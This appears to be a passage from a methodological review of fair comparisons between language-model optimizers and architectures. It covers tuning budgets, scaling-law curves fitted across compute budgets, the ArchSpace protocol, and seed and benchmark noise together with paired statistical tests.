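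Researchers therefore need to check every method's settings at the model size and training length for which they make the claim. The doubling and halving test by Qiu and colleagues is a reasonable minimum, but changing one setting at a time can still miss an improvement that requires changing two together. This could happen with learning rate and weight decay because, according to the Hyperball paper, how fast a weight matrix changes direction depends mainly on their product.

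Transfer rules can't replace such checks, because the rules conflict. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) compares three published rules for weight decay with Muon. One makes weight decay proportional to 1/*U*, where *U* is the amount of training text. Another makes it proportional to 1/√(*UN*), where *N* is the number of parameters, and the third, from Qiu and colleagues, makes it proportional to 1/width. Doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its parameters, and also its training text if the number of tokens per parameter is fixed. The first two rules would then cut the weight decay to a quarter, while the third would halve it. Other experiments, however, have found that larger models benefit from more weight decay.

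The rules for setting the learning rate are also incomplete. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) confirms that μP, unlike ordinary scaling, approximately preserves Muon's best learning rate across widths. But *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which such transfer worked mainly early in training, unless developers also adjusted the weight decay. In *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), the best peak learning rate was inversely proportional to the cube root of the training length, so a run eight times as long needed half the rate.

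A simpler shortcut, used in *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), is to rescale Muon's updates to the typical size of AdamW's and then reuse AdamW's learning rate and weight decay. Qiu and colleagues consider this way of scaling Muon's learning rate incorrect. A comparison that relied on it could make Muon look worse than it is, because Muon would use settings converted from AdamW's tuned ones instead of being tuned itself.

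### What an equal tuning budget means

The simplest definition of an equal budget is the same number of trials. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, gave AdamW and Muon 23 combinations of settings each on two small language models and two image tasks. They then calculated the expected gap between the best of the 23 and the best a researcher would find by trying only some of them at random, using validation loss averaged over training. With one trial, the expected gap was 7.5% for AdamW and 13.7% for Muon. With five trials it was 0.4% and 1.7%, and with ten it was 0.1% and 0.7%. A budget of one or two trials would therefore have favoured AdamW, even though Muon reached a lower test loss in all 20 paired runs with the chosen settings.

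Equal numbers of trials don't always take equal compute. In the software that Akhtar and colleagues used, Muon processed language data at 38% of AdamW's speed on the smaller model and 47% on the larger. In the time needed for 23 Muon trials, AdamW could have completed about 61 on the smaller model or 49 on the larger. Giving both methods the same number of hours instead of trials would therefore have allowed a much more thorough search for AdamW. But most of the slowdown came from an unoptimized implementation on very small models, and good software can reduce the extra time per step to less than 10%. Researchers who compare methods by hours should use equally efficient software for both or state that their result applies only to the programs they tested.

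Compute is a better unit for the tuning budget than the number of trials when trials differ in length or model size. A team that tunes one method with full-length runs and another with the same number of short runs has not treated them equally. The budget should also include the small-model experiments used to develop any transfer rule. If a method needs fewer trials because it has fewer sensitive settings, as Muon did in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, an equal compute budget lets it benefit from that advantage.

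The search range matters as much as the number of trials. A search over weight decays from 0.05 to 0.2 could find AdamW's best value but would miss Lion's and Kron's, even with a hundred trials. Using the same range for every method is therefore not neutral. A better rule is to extend the range whenever the best value falls at its edge. Akhtar and colleagues did this after their first 12 trials, and their final learning rates for both optimizers lay inside the range.

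Both sides also need to tune for the same result, which should be the one the claim is about. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that although Muon had the advantage in pretraining, models trained with AdamW performed better after fine-tuning once they had seen enough pretraining text. Larger models reached this point at fewer tokens per parameter. Settings chosen for the lowest pretraining loss may therefore be wrong for a claim about the finished model.

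Prior knowledge is the hardest part to equalize. AdamW's users have spent nearly a decade finding good values, and anyone who starts from them benefits from thousands of trials without having to run them. A new method's inventors have usually run many trials too, and they may have tuned it more than they tuned the baseline. Wen and colleagues started each optimizer from settings close to those its inventors had published, which gives every method some of this benefit, but not the same amount. The original version of Muon, for instance, applied no weight decay to the matrices it updated, and Semenov and colleagues found that adding it helped a great deal. A comparison run before anyone knew this could have given Muon and AdamW the same compute and number of trials and still underestimated Muon, because its weight decay would not have been among the settings to tune.

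## Comparing models across compute budgets

Even a well-tuned comparison usually covers only one model size, while developers want to know which design will be better in a much larger model that they have the budget to train only once. The better design can change with model size. Some optimizers' advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, and an architecture's performance relative to others can also improve or worsen with size.

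Model size is also a choice within a fixed budget. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOPs, so the same compute can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. In the best-known case, from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using the same compute but four times as much text. If Chinchilla had also had a new attention mechanism, readers could easily have credited it for a gain that came from a better split between model size and text.

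### From a single score to a curve

To deal with both problems, researchers train each design at several compute budgets and look for the best model size at each one. They call the search at one budget an IsoFLOP sweep, because every run uses the same number of FLOPs. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, ran one at 10¹⁹ FLOPs for a design called Qwen3.5:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
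|---|---|---|
| 93 million | 14.8 billion | 3.212 |
| 202 million | 6.7 billion | 3.085 |
| 407 million | 3.4 billion | 3.035 |
| 736 million | 1.9 billion | 3.060 |
| 1.21 billion | 1.2 billion | 3.116 |
| 1.79 billion | 0.8 billion | 3.184 |

The smallest model is trained on the most text but has too few parameters to make good use of it, and the largest is trained on too little. With ten times the compute, the best size rose to 1.21 billion parameters. A comparison that gives every design 400 million parameters could therefore test one design at its best size and another at a size far from its best.

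The lowest losses at the different budgets usually lie close to a curve of the form

*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + α*C*^(−γ)

*C* is the training compute. *L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The constant α sets how high the curve lies above *L*∞, and γ sets how quickly it falls. If γ is 0.15, ten times the compute removes 29% of the loss above *L*∞.

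This formula follows from a more detailed one. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used version, which in simpler notation is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *L*∞ + *A*/*N*^a + *B*/*D*^b

The second term shrinks with model size and the third with the amount of training text. For a fixed product *ND*, the loss is lowest where a*A*/*N*^a = b*B*/*D*^b. At that point, shifting a little compute between size and text no longer lowers the loss. Both terms then fall as *C*^−γ, where γ = ab/(a + b). *N* is a poor measure of size for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *SMELT* (2026) replaces it with compute per token, so dense and sparse models can be compared on one scale.

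### Two curves that cross

Suppose researchers fit curves to an old and a new design, measuring *C* in units of 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and get these invented results:

- old design: *L* = 2 + 1.50 *C*^(−0.15)
- new design: *L* = 2 + 1.60 *C*^(−0.17)

| Training compute (FLOPs) | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, old design | 3.500 | 3.062 | 2.752 | 2.532 |
| Loss, new design | 3.600 | 3.082 | 2.731 | 2.494 |
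| Compute the old design needs to match the new one, as a multiple | 0.65 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 1.63 |

The curves cross where 1.60/1.50 = *C*^0.02, at about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs. A team limited to 10¹⁹ FLOPs would reject the new design, which a team with 10²⁰ would adopt.

At 10²⁰ FLOPs the new design reaches a loss of 2.7313, which is 0.020, or less than 1%, lower than the old design's. To find how much compute the old design would need to match it, we solve 2 + 1.50 *C*^(−0.15) = 2.7313, which gives *C* = (1.50/0.7313)^(1/0.15) ≈ 120, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The new design's compute-equivalent gain is therefore 1.2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) defines the term so that an innovation that halves the compute needed for a given loss has a gain of 2. *SMELT* instead reports the fraction of compute saved, so the old design's need for 20% more compute would appear there as a saving of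 1 − 100/120, or 17%.

The conversion also magnifies errors. If the new design's loss were 0.01 higher than measured, the gain would be 1.10, and if it were 0.01 lower, the gain would be 1.32. The old design matches the new one's loss slightly beyond 10²⁰ FLOPs, so if that was the largest budget tested, the result relies on extrapolation. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* avoids this by starting from the weaker model's loss at 10²⁰ FLOPs and finding where the stronger model's curve reaches it. In the invented case, the new design reaches the old one's loss of 2.752 at 0.85 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a gain of 1.18. The two methods give similar results here, but in that study the gap was so wide that the weaker model's curve would have had to be extrapolated to several times the largest budget.

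A gain that grows with compute also appears in real models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared modern Transformers with LSTMs, using models of up to 29 million parameters and tuning the learning rate for both. The Transformer's gain was 7.9 at an easy loss target and 29 at a harder one, and extrapolating to the compute levels of 2017 gave about 77. However, undoing four later improvements to the Transformer left the slope of its curve almost unchanged, so the gain from those improvements was about the same at every budget. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had used published results to estimate a single gain of 7.2 for the Transformer, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. If the gain grows with compute, no single number can be right for both small and large models.

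Comparing loss curves is more reliable than comparing their fitted exponents. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) makes this point about looped models, which pass text through the same layers several times. It compares their lowest losses with those of an ordinary model because the exponents were not directly comparable. At equal compute, models with two passes had losses 0.03 to 0.06 higher than the ordinary model across six budgets, and models with eight passes had losses 0.09 to 0.12 higher.

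### Modifications that did not carry over

The case for testing at several scales grew out of a more basic question about whether published improvements work in other codebases. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 modifications of the Transformer in one Google codebase. The baseline had 223 million parameters, and nearly every variant matched either its size or its compute. They pretrained each model on about 34 billion tokens with almost the same settings, then fine-tuned it on SuperGLUE, summarization and question answering. They also trained each architecture from scratch to translate English into German.

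Most of the modifications did not help. Some small changes did, such as switching the activation function to SwiGLU, which lowered the loss from 1.838 to 1.789. Most of the other successful designs had more parameters, ran more slowly or came from the codebase used for the tests. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model, had the lowest loss (1.758), with five times the baseline's parameters but about the same compute. To check for programming mistakes, Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 modifications to review the code. Six replied, and all said it was correct.

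The shared settings are a more serious worry, because they came from the T5 model, whose design the baseline closely follows. Narang and colleagues examined this concern using the Universal Transformer, a looped design. An eighth of the way through pretraining, its loss was 2.40, compared with 2.18 for the baseline. They tried 25 other configurations, and only two lowered its loss. The best reached 2.265, which closed more than half of the gap but still trailed the baseline. They argued that a useful improvement shouldn't depend much on the settings. Like any common protocol, that standard counts against a good design that needs a different learning rate.

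Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, extended this kind of comparison to different sizes. They trained more than 100 models from ten families, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same web text for the same number of steps. These are some of the SuperGLUE scores after fine-tuning:

| SuperGLUE score | Tiny | Small | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
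| Standard Transformer | 56.9 | 65.3 | 74.0 | 78.3 | 81.5 |
| Evolved Transformer (found by automated search) | 57.1 | 66.2 | 70.5 | 77.1 | 78.3 |
| Mixture of softmaxes (a different output layer) | 57.9 | 67.1 | 73.9 | 79.7 | 81.4 |
| Performer (a cheaper form of attention) | 48.8 | 51.1 | 53.4 | 52.4 | – |

The Evolved Transformer leads slightly at the two smallest sizes and trails at the other three. Its early leads are under one point and it used a little more compute there, so they are weaker evidence of a real difference than its later deficits. The mixture of softmaxes ties with the standard model at the largest size but uses 1.8 times as much compute to process the same text. Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each family's loss against compute. The standard Transformer had the steepest slope, at 0.54, compared with 0.44 for the Evolved Transformer and 0.25 for the Performer.

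Every model behind these slopes was trained for the same number of steps, whatever its size, with no search for the best split of compute between model size and training length, so the slopes don't come from compute-optimal curves. A design can also get a poor slope because the researchers scaled it up badly. The Switch Transformer had one of the lowest slopes (0.23), but Tay and colleagues warned that their scaling of its largest version was far from optimal.

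A recent follow-up, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), found similar changes of rank. It tested 19 newer modifications at 1.2 billion parameters, using one recipe and 23 billion tokens. After correction for the number of comparisons, only Softpick (by 0.9 points) and HybridNorm (by 0.7) improved the average over 12 tasks. At 3 billion parameters, HybridNorm failed to train under the same recipe in all three attempts. Softpick and six other promising candidates still beat the baseline, by 0.9 to 1.7 points, but their order changed, with Softpick falling from first to sixth and the seventh-placed modification rising to first.

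Zhao and colleagues conclude that runs at 1.2 billion parameters can show whether a change helps, but not which change will help most in a larger model. Their design leaves some doubt about the cause because model size and relative training length changed together. Both sizes trained on about 23 billion tokens, so the larger model got roughly 8 tokens per parameter and the smaller one 19. HybridNorm might also have trained successfully with a lower learning rate.

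### How ArchSpace tests a new design

ArchSpace, which a team led from the Shanghai AI Laboratory released in November 2026, turns these lessons into a standard procedure. Anyone who proposes an architecture compares it with one of two baselines, Qwen3.5 or OLMo3. Both use ordinary attention in every fourth layer and a method that takes less compute in the other three. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet in those layers, and OLMo3 uses attention limited to the last 4,096 tokens. Every model uses the same training data and the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. The loss is an average over eleven kinds of text.

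In the first phase, the contributor trains models at 10¹⁸, 3 × 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹, 3 × 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOPs. Three settings offer different amounts of retuning:

| Setting | What the new design takes from the baseline | Training runs | Total compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model size, amount of text, learning rate and batch size | 5 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 2 | Learning rate and batch size | 20 to 30 | 6 to 9 × 10²⁰ |
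| 3 | Only the starting point for the search | 320 to 480 | 0.9 to 1.4 × 10²² |

The last row assumes a search over four learning rates and four batch sizes for each model, as in Wang and colleagues' example. The totals assume that every run starts from scratch, but runs that differ only in their budget can share their early training, which reduces the compute.

Wang and colleagues carried out the full search for both baselines and fitted this formula to the lowest losses:

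*L*(*M*, *D*) = *L*∞ + (α₁*M*^(−γ₁) + α₂*D*^(−γ₂))^γ₃

*M* is the training compute per token, so *C* = *MD*. If γ₃ were 1, this would be the usual formula, in which size and text contribute separately. The fitted values of γ₃ were 0.51 and 0.40, which means a larger model benefits more from extra text. Fitting γ₃ instead of fixing it at 1 reduced the formula's average error on the best runs from 0.48% to 0.13% for Qwen3.5 and from 0.62% to 0.11% for OLMo3. A second term predicts how much the loss rises when the learning rate or batch size is wrong.

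The complete formula matched the losses of all the runs in the search with an average error of 0.25% for Qwen3.5 and 0.27% for OLMo3, but the team had used those runs to fit it. Four new runs with two to ten times the largest budget provided a better test, and the average error on them was 0.32%. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, an error of 0.25% in the loss corresponds to about 5% or 6% of the compute, so the method can detect a compute-equivalent gain of 1.3 fairly easily, but not one of 1.03.

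The second phase checks whether a gain lasts through much longer training. Contributors train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 150 billion tokens, then on 10 billion more with passages of up to 64,000 tokens, and test it on mathematics, question answering and long documents. Each run takes 1.2 to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about ten times as much as all of Setting 1. The formula predicted losses less accurately in this phase, overestimating the loss of every Qwen3.5 run, by 1% on average. These models were trained on about 130 tokens per parameter, compared with about 10 for the longest first-phase runs of that size.

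ArchSpace also keeps a public record of each proposal. The contributor posts the idea, the baseline and the test plan, then submits the code, trained models, training logs and results. The submission must include failed trials and the choices made during the search. Reviewers check whether the experiments support the conclusion, and an accepted design can become a baseline for later proposals. Wang and colleagues argue that companies rarely explain which ideas they abandoned, so other researchers can't learn from those ideas. Their paper reports results only for the two baselines, so it doesn't yet show how well the process works for a new design.

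### Whose settings the new design inherits

Setting 1 saves compute by reusing the baseline's choices, but these may suit the baseline better than the new design. The published results allow a rough check, treating OLMo3 as the new design and Qwen3.5 as its baseline. Setting 1 would pick OLMo3's best model size at all five budgets, and its best learning rate and batch size at the three smallest. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, the learning rate and batch size would both be twice OLMo3's best measured values, but the formula predicts a loss only about 0.004 above the optimum, compared with a gap of 0.034 between the two designs.

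That is reassuring for designs as similar as these two. A less conventional architecture could lose much more, and it might not lose the same amount at every budget. Lourie and colleagues found that small models are especially sensitive to their settings. In their random searches, 7.9% of configurations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. When they tried only 4 configurations at each scale, they could see no scaling law. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it predicted larger models accurately only with 256.

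Poorly chosen training settings can distort the slope of a loss curve as well as its height. If they hurt a new design's small models more than its large ones, the design's curve will start too high and fall too steeply, so the design may seem about to overtake the baseline when it isn't. Reusing the baseline's settings would then favour the baseline in the measured range but favour the new design when the curves are extrapolated.

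Uneven tuning also contributed to an early disagreement about scaling laws. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) reports that the first scaling study of language models found that the best model size grows with compute as *C*^0.73, while the later Chinchilla study found *C*^0.5. Researchers traced the disagreement to how the studies counted parameters, how long they raised the learning rate at the start of training, and how unevenly they tuned models of different sizes. In their own experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that the amount of tuning had a large effect and the method of counting parameters had little.

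### How far the curves can be trusted

The two ArchSpace baselines also show how quickly extrapolation becomes unreliable as a way to rank designs. This is Qwen3.5's lead over OLMo3:

| Difference in loss | 10¹⁸ FLOPs | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ | 10²¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best measured runs | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.034 | – |
| Fitted curves | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.026 | 0.002 |

According to the curves, OLMo3 nearly catches up with Qwen3.5 at 10²¹ FLOPs. But for each design's largest run beyond the fitted range, the formula overestimated Qwen3.5's loss by 0.008 and underestimated OLMo3's by 0.012. Both errors make Qwen3.5's lead look too small, and together they are ten times the predicted gap. An average error of 0.32% is good for predicting a single model's loss, but too large for us to determine whether these curves meet.

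Measuring the loss too early can also change the ranking. In the ArchSpace runs, the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant and then falls during the last 20% of training. Wang and colleagues trained the 1-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 with 11 combinations of learning rate and batch size. Just before the learning rate began to fall, a run with a rate of 0.0008 had the lowest loss, and one with a rate of 0.003 and the same batch size ranked eighth. By the end of training, the 0.003 run ranked first and the 0.0008 run ranked last. These runs all used one architecture, but the ranking of two architectures that need different learning rates could change in the same way. ArchSpace therefore compares only models that have completed their learning-rate schedules.

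The winning learning rate was also 3.6 times the value the formula had predicted. Because the loss changes slowly around its minimum, a formula can predict the loss well and still predict the best settings poorly. Wang and colleagues recommend using its predictions only to start a search. They didn't retune OLMo3 for the second phase, where its final loss was 0.050 higher than Qwen3.5's after about 16% less compute. The 11 Qwen3.5 runs differed in loss by up to 0.024, so tuning alone could plausibly account for part of that gap.

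### When a lower loss does not mean a better model

All these curves predict loss, and researchers disagree about how well loss predicts useful abilities. Lourie and colleagues rely on an earlier finding that models with the same pretraining data and loss have the same capabilities, even when their architectures differ. If this held generally, a loss curve would be enough to choose a design.

Some unusual architectures are clear exceptions. Tay and colleagues trained three models that reached a loss of 1.61 on the same text. After fine-tuning, the standard Transformer scored 78.3 on SuperGLUE. The Funnel Transformer, which shortens the text as it passes through the network, scored 68.0, and the MLP-Mixer, which has no attention in the part that reads the input, scored 58.9. Zhao and colleagues found something similar without fine-tuning. Replacing the softmax in attention with a sigmoid function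 raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the average task score by 16 points. Another modification raised the loss by 13% over the baseline but lowered the average score by only 6 points.

Loss is still a useful first filter. Across the variants that Narang and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between pretraining performance and task scores was 0.87 for SuperGLUE, 0.80 for summarization and 0.69 for question answering. But a model with one form of attention scored 17 points below the baseline on SuperGLUE, though its loss was only 2% higher (1.874 versus 1.838). Loss seems to predict task scores most reliably for small changes to a standard Transformer and least reliably for changes to attention, which many new designs alter.

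Task scores can also mislead at this scale. After pretraining, ArchSpace's Qwen3.5 model scored 26.5% on multiple-choice ARC questions, barely better than guessing among four options. After the extra 10 billion tokens it scored 67.2%, while its scores on HellaSwag and on a test of predicting a passage's last word fell by 2 to 3 points. Because the ARC gain was so large after so little training, much of it probably came from learning to handle the multiple-choice format, as with the older models that caught up on MMLU after brief fine-tuning. A comparison of two architectures on ARC before this stage would probably have shown a tie, even if one model had learned more science than the other.

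## Random variation and selective reporting

Two training runs of the same network with the same recipe give different scores, because the starting weights and the order of the training examples are random. This variation is part of the noise term *N* in accuracy = *f*(*A*, *T*, *N*), and matching *A* and *T* does not reduce it. Noise alone can produce a gap between two models' scores, and the gap grows if one team runs its model many times and reports the best result.

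When Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with 100 seeds, accuracy on ImageNet ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points. On ImageNet-V2, which has a fifth as many photographs, accuracy ranged from 67.39% to 68.69%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The seed that did best on ImageNet-V2 was about average on ImageNet, so much of its advantage was luck with a particular set of photographs.

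Chance also raised the team's headline result slightly. The 80.4% for the longest recipe came from one seed, while the average over ten seeds was 80.24%. Another seed reached 80.54% when the researchers cropped the test images slightly differently, but they considered this overfitting and advised against reporting it.

### Starting weights and data order

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separates the randomness due to starting weights from that due to data order, using five runs of a 300-million-parameter language model for each condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects added up as independent errors, the last figure would be √(0.0076² + 0.0072²) = 0.0105. The measured figure is lower because training amplifies small differences, so either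 source alone produces most of the variation. Five runs are too few to tell which source is larger.

Holding the data order fixed removes little of the noise. Allen-Zhu trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with eight seeds and found that benchmark scores still varied substantially when only the starting weights changed.

A published standard deviation can leave out one of these sources by accident. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed set the starting weights but not the data order. All three runs in each group used the examples in the same order, so the paper describes its standard deviations as a lower bound.

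Two architectures can start from different parameter values even when they share a seed. The seed fixes the sequence of random numbers, and each parameter block takes the next numbers in that sequence, so building the blocks in a different order gives some of them different values. This caused a false interaction between architecture and training data in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. Of the 140 parameter blocks that the architectures shared, 53 started with different values, and copying the values from one architecture to the other changed the estimated interaction from −0.69 to +0.07. Comparing the starting values before training would reveal such a mismatch.

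### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Chance affects the results of models like BERT in both pretraining and fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues fine-tuned their AMOS model with five random seeds and found standard deviations of 0.1 points on MNLI, 1.4 on RTE and 1.5 on CoLA. All five runs started from the same pretrained model, so these figures don't include variation from pretraining.

In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained 25 copies of the smaller BERT model with different starting weights and data orders. Each copy took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They fine-tuned every copy five times on each GLUE task and averaged the results. On most tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 copies. It beat all of them on QQP and did worse on SQuAD. Those exceptions could reflect small differences in the training setup as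 well as chance.

Meng and colleagues cite this work as showing that copies of a model that differ only in their pretraining seed can score 2 to 5 points apart on the small GLUE tasks. A 3-point gain on RTE from a single pretraining run is therefore very little evidence that a new pretraining method is better. MNLI is more reliable, but the same concern applies to AMOS's 0.3-point gain on it over the team's own control. That gain is large compared with the variation between fine-tuning seeds, but the team pretrained each model only once.

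The pretraining seed can matter even when it barely affects the pretraining loss. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small Transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and the test examples combined the two groups. The final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but test accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. When Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning of seven models with 14 seeds each, accuracy varied much less than that for most of the seven.

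Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30%. A team that pretrained five models would have about a 76% chance (0.946⁵) of getting none that reached 30%. A team that got one by luck might credit its architecture. Choosing the model with the lowest loss would not help much, since the 27 models with the lowest losses included only two of the 15. The task is artificial and its test is unusually demanding. Most of the models did well on new questions of the kind they were trained on, so the result is mainly a reason for caution about tests that differ from the training examples.

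### Larger models

Current studies of larger models usually use three training seeds at most. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports results for models trained on random samples of a web-text collection. Across three training seeds, the standard deviation of the average score was 0.41 points at 1.34 billion parameters and 0.09 at 3.33 billion. Across different random samples of documents, it was 0.26 and 0.45 points, respectively. For the larger model, the choice of documents seems to have mattered more than the training seed.

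But three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the measured value to six times it, so the standard deviation measured as 0.09 could really be above 0.5. Such figures are therefore weak evidence that large models are nearly free of noise.

Some effects are large enough to show up in every run. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a short stage of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. With three seeds for each method, the gains on HellaSwag and on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, were large every time. But the effect on BLiMP, a grammar test, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single seed could have suggested either that the method harms grammar or that it helps.

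A run can also fail outright. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) examines three 410-million-parameter runs from PolyPythia, a set of models pretrained repeatedly with different seeds, and finds that one behaved quite differently from the other two. A failure like this can dominate an average of three scores, so researchers should also report the individual scores.

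### The choice of checkpoint

Scores also change during a single run. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of ARC science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints (saved copies). A team that compares its own best checkpoint with a rival's last one has an advantage unrelated to the architecture. Wightman and colleagues used only the final checkpoint in their seed experiment because picking the best one would have been much like picking the best seed.

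Heineman and colleagues use this variation to estimate a benchmark's noise without extra training. They divide the standard deviation of the last few checkpoints' scores by the average of those scores. To check the method, they trained ten models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). This correlation helps identify noisy benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of variation are equally large, so checkpoints from one run can't replace separate runs when testing whether a gain is real.

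A noisy benchmark can still be useful if good and bad models score far apart on it. Heineman and colleagues define signal as the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the average score. The ratio of signal to noise correlated at 0.79 with how often small models trained on different data ranked in the same order as their 1-billion-parameter versions. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this agreement well.

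### Errors from a finite test set

A benchmark contains only some of the questions its makers could have asked. If a model would get a proportion *p* of all such questions right, its score on *n* of them has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 85% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.1 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about ±2.2 points. On a 30-question competition such as AIME, the margin is far wider, even without the seed variation that Hochlehnert and colleagues found there.

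This calculation doesn't include variation between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives the sampling error of a 1,000-question benchmark as ±3.4 points, slightly above the formula's maximum of ±3.1. When the researchers repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds, scores varied by about twice as much. They had previously compared recipes as if a repeated run would give exactly the same score.

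When two models answer the same questions, a paired test is more precise because many questions are easy or hard for both. Only the questions on which the models differ matter. If the new model alone is right on *b* questions and the old model alone is right on *c*, the gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, and if there is no real difference its standard error is about √(*b* + *c*)/*n*. Suppose the new model gets 860 of 1,000 questions right and the old one 850:

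- If *b* = 40 and *c* = 30, the standard error is 0.84 points, and a 1-point gain could easily be chance.
- If *b* = 12 and *c* = 2, it is 0.37 points, and the same gain is good evidence that this new model is better than this old one.

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* shows how few questions can produce a gain. Its second model scored 0.22 points higher overall than its first, and about three-quarters of that came from GlobalPIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge with 203 questions. Given how the benchmark weights its questions, that improvement works out to a net three questions. Even if the second model got every question right that the first did, so that only three results changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance one time in four.

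### Errors from a handful of runs

A paired test on questions compares two particular models. To claim that one architecture is better than another, researchers also need several training runs of each. For averages over *n*_A and *n*_B runs with standard deviations *s*_A and *s*_B, the standard error of the difference is

√(*s*_A²/*n*_A + *s*_B²/*n*_B)

Suppose a team trains two architectures five times each and gets these invented scores, listed from lowest to highest:

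| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 83.4 | 84.1 | 85.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 85.0 |
| New | 84.6 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 86.0 |

The standard deviations are 1.27 and 1.19, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.27²/5 + 1.19²/5) = 0.78. With so few runs, the 95% interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either way, from −0.8 to +2.8 points. The new architecture could be anywhere from slightly worse to almost 3 points better. The team would need about 25 runs of each architecture, the same as the number of MultiBERTs, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 1-point gain at this noise level.

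The same ten scores would be much stronger evidence if each column were a natural pair. If "new" meant an extra training stage applied to the five old models, for example, the gains would be 1.2, 1.1, 0.8, 0.7 and 1.2 points, and their mean would have a standard error of only 0.10 and a 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.3. But the pairs have to come from the design of the experiment, because sorting unrelated runs and matching them afterwards would create false precision.

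Pairing runs by seed can prevent a misleading comparison, even with only two runs per model. The final method in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* beat its starting model on a set of fine-tuned tasks by 0.10 points with one fine-tuning seed and by 0.31 with another. Switching from the first seed to the second raised the starting model's score by 0.37. Testing the final method with the first seed and the starting model with the second would therefore have made the final method look 0.27 points worse.

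Sellam and colleagues developed a test, the Multi-Bootstrap, that accounts for both the runs and the questions. It works by resampling:

1. Draw as many pretraining seeds as there are in the experiment, at random and with repeats allowed.
2. Draw as many test questions as there are in the benchmark, in the same way.
3. Calculate the difference between the two methods' average scores on this sample.
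4. Repeat this many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000) and count how often the difference has the wrong sign. That fraction is the p-value.

If both methods start from the same pretrained models, each sample uses the same seeds for both. If the methods need separate pretraining, as two architectures usually do, each sample draws seeds separately for each method but still uses the same questions for both.

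Sellam and colleagues applied this to gender bias, measured as the correlation between a model's errors and the real share of women in 60 occupations. They trained BERT on text with gendered pronouns swapped. A short extra stage of training on this text reduced the correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, with a paired p-value of 0.001, even though the correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across the original models. Pretraining on the swapped text from the beginning seemed to reduce it by another 0.06, but the p-value was 0.132. Resampling only the occupations would have given a p-value of 0.053. Resampling only the seeds would have given 0.005, so a researcher who ignored the limited number of occupations would have reported a clear improvement.

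### The best of 20 runs

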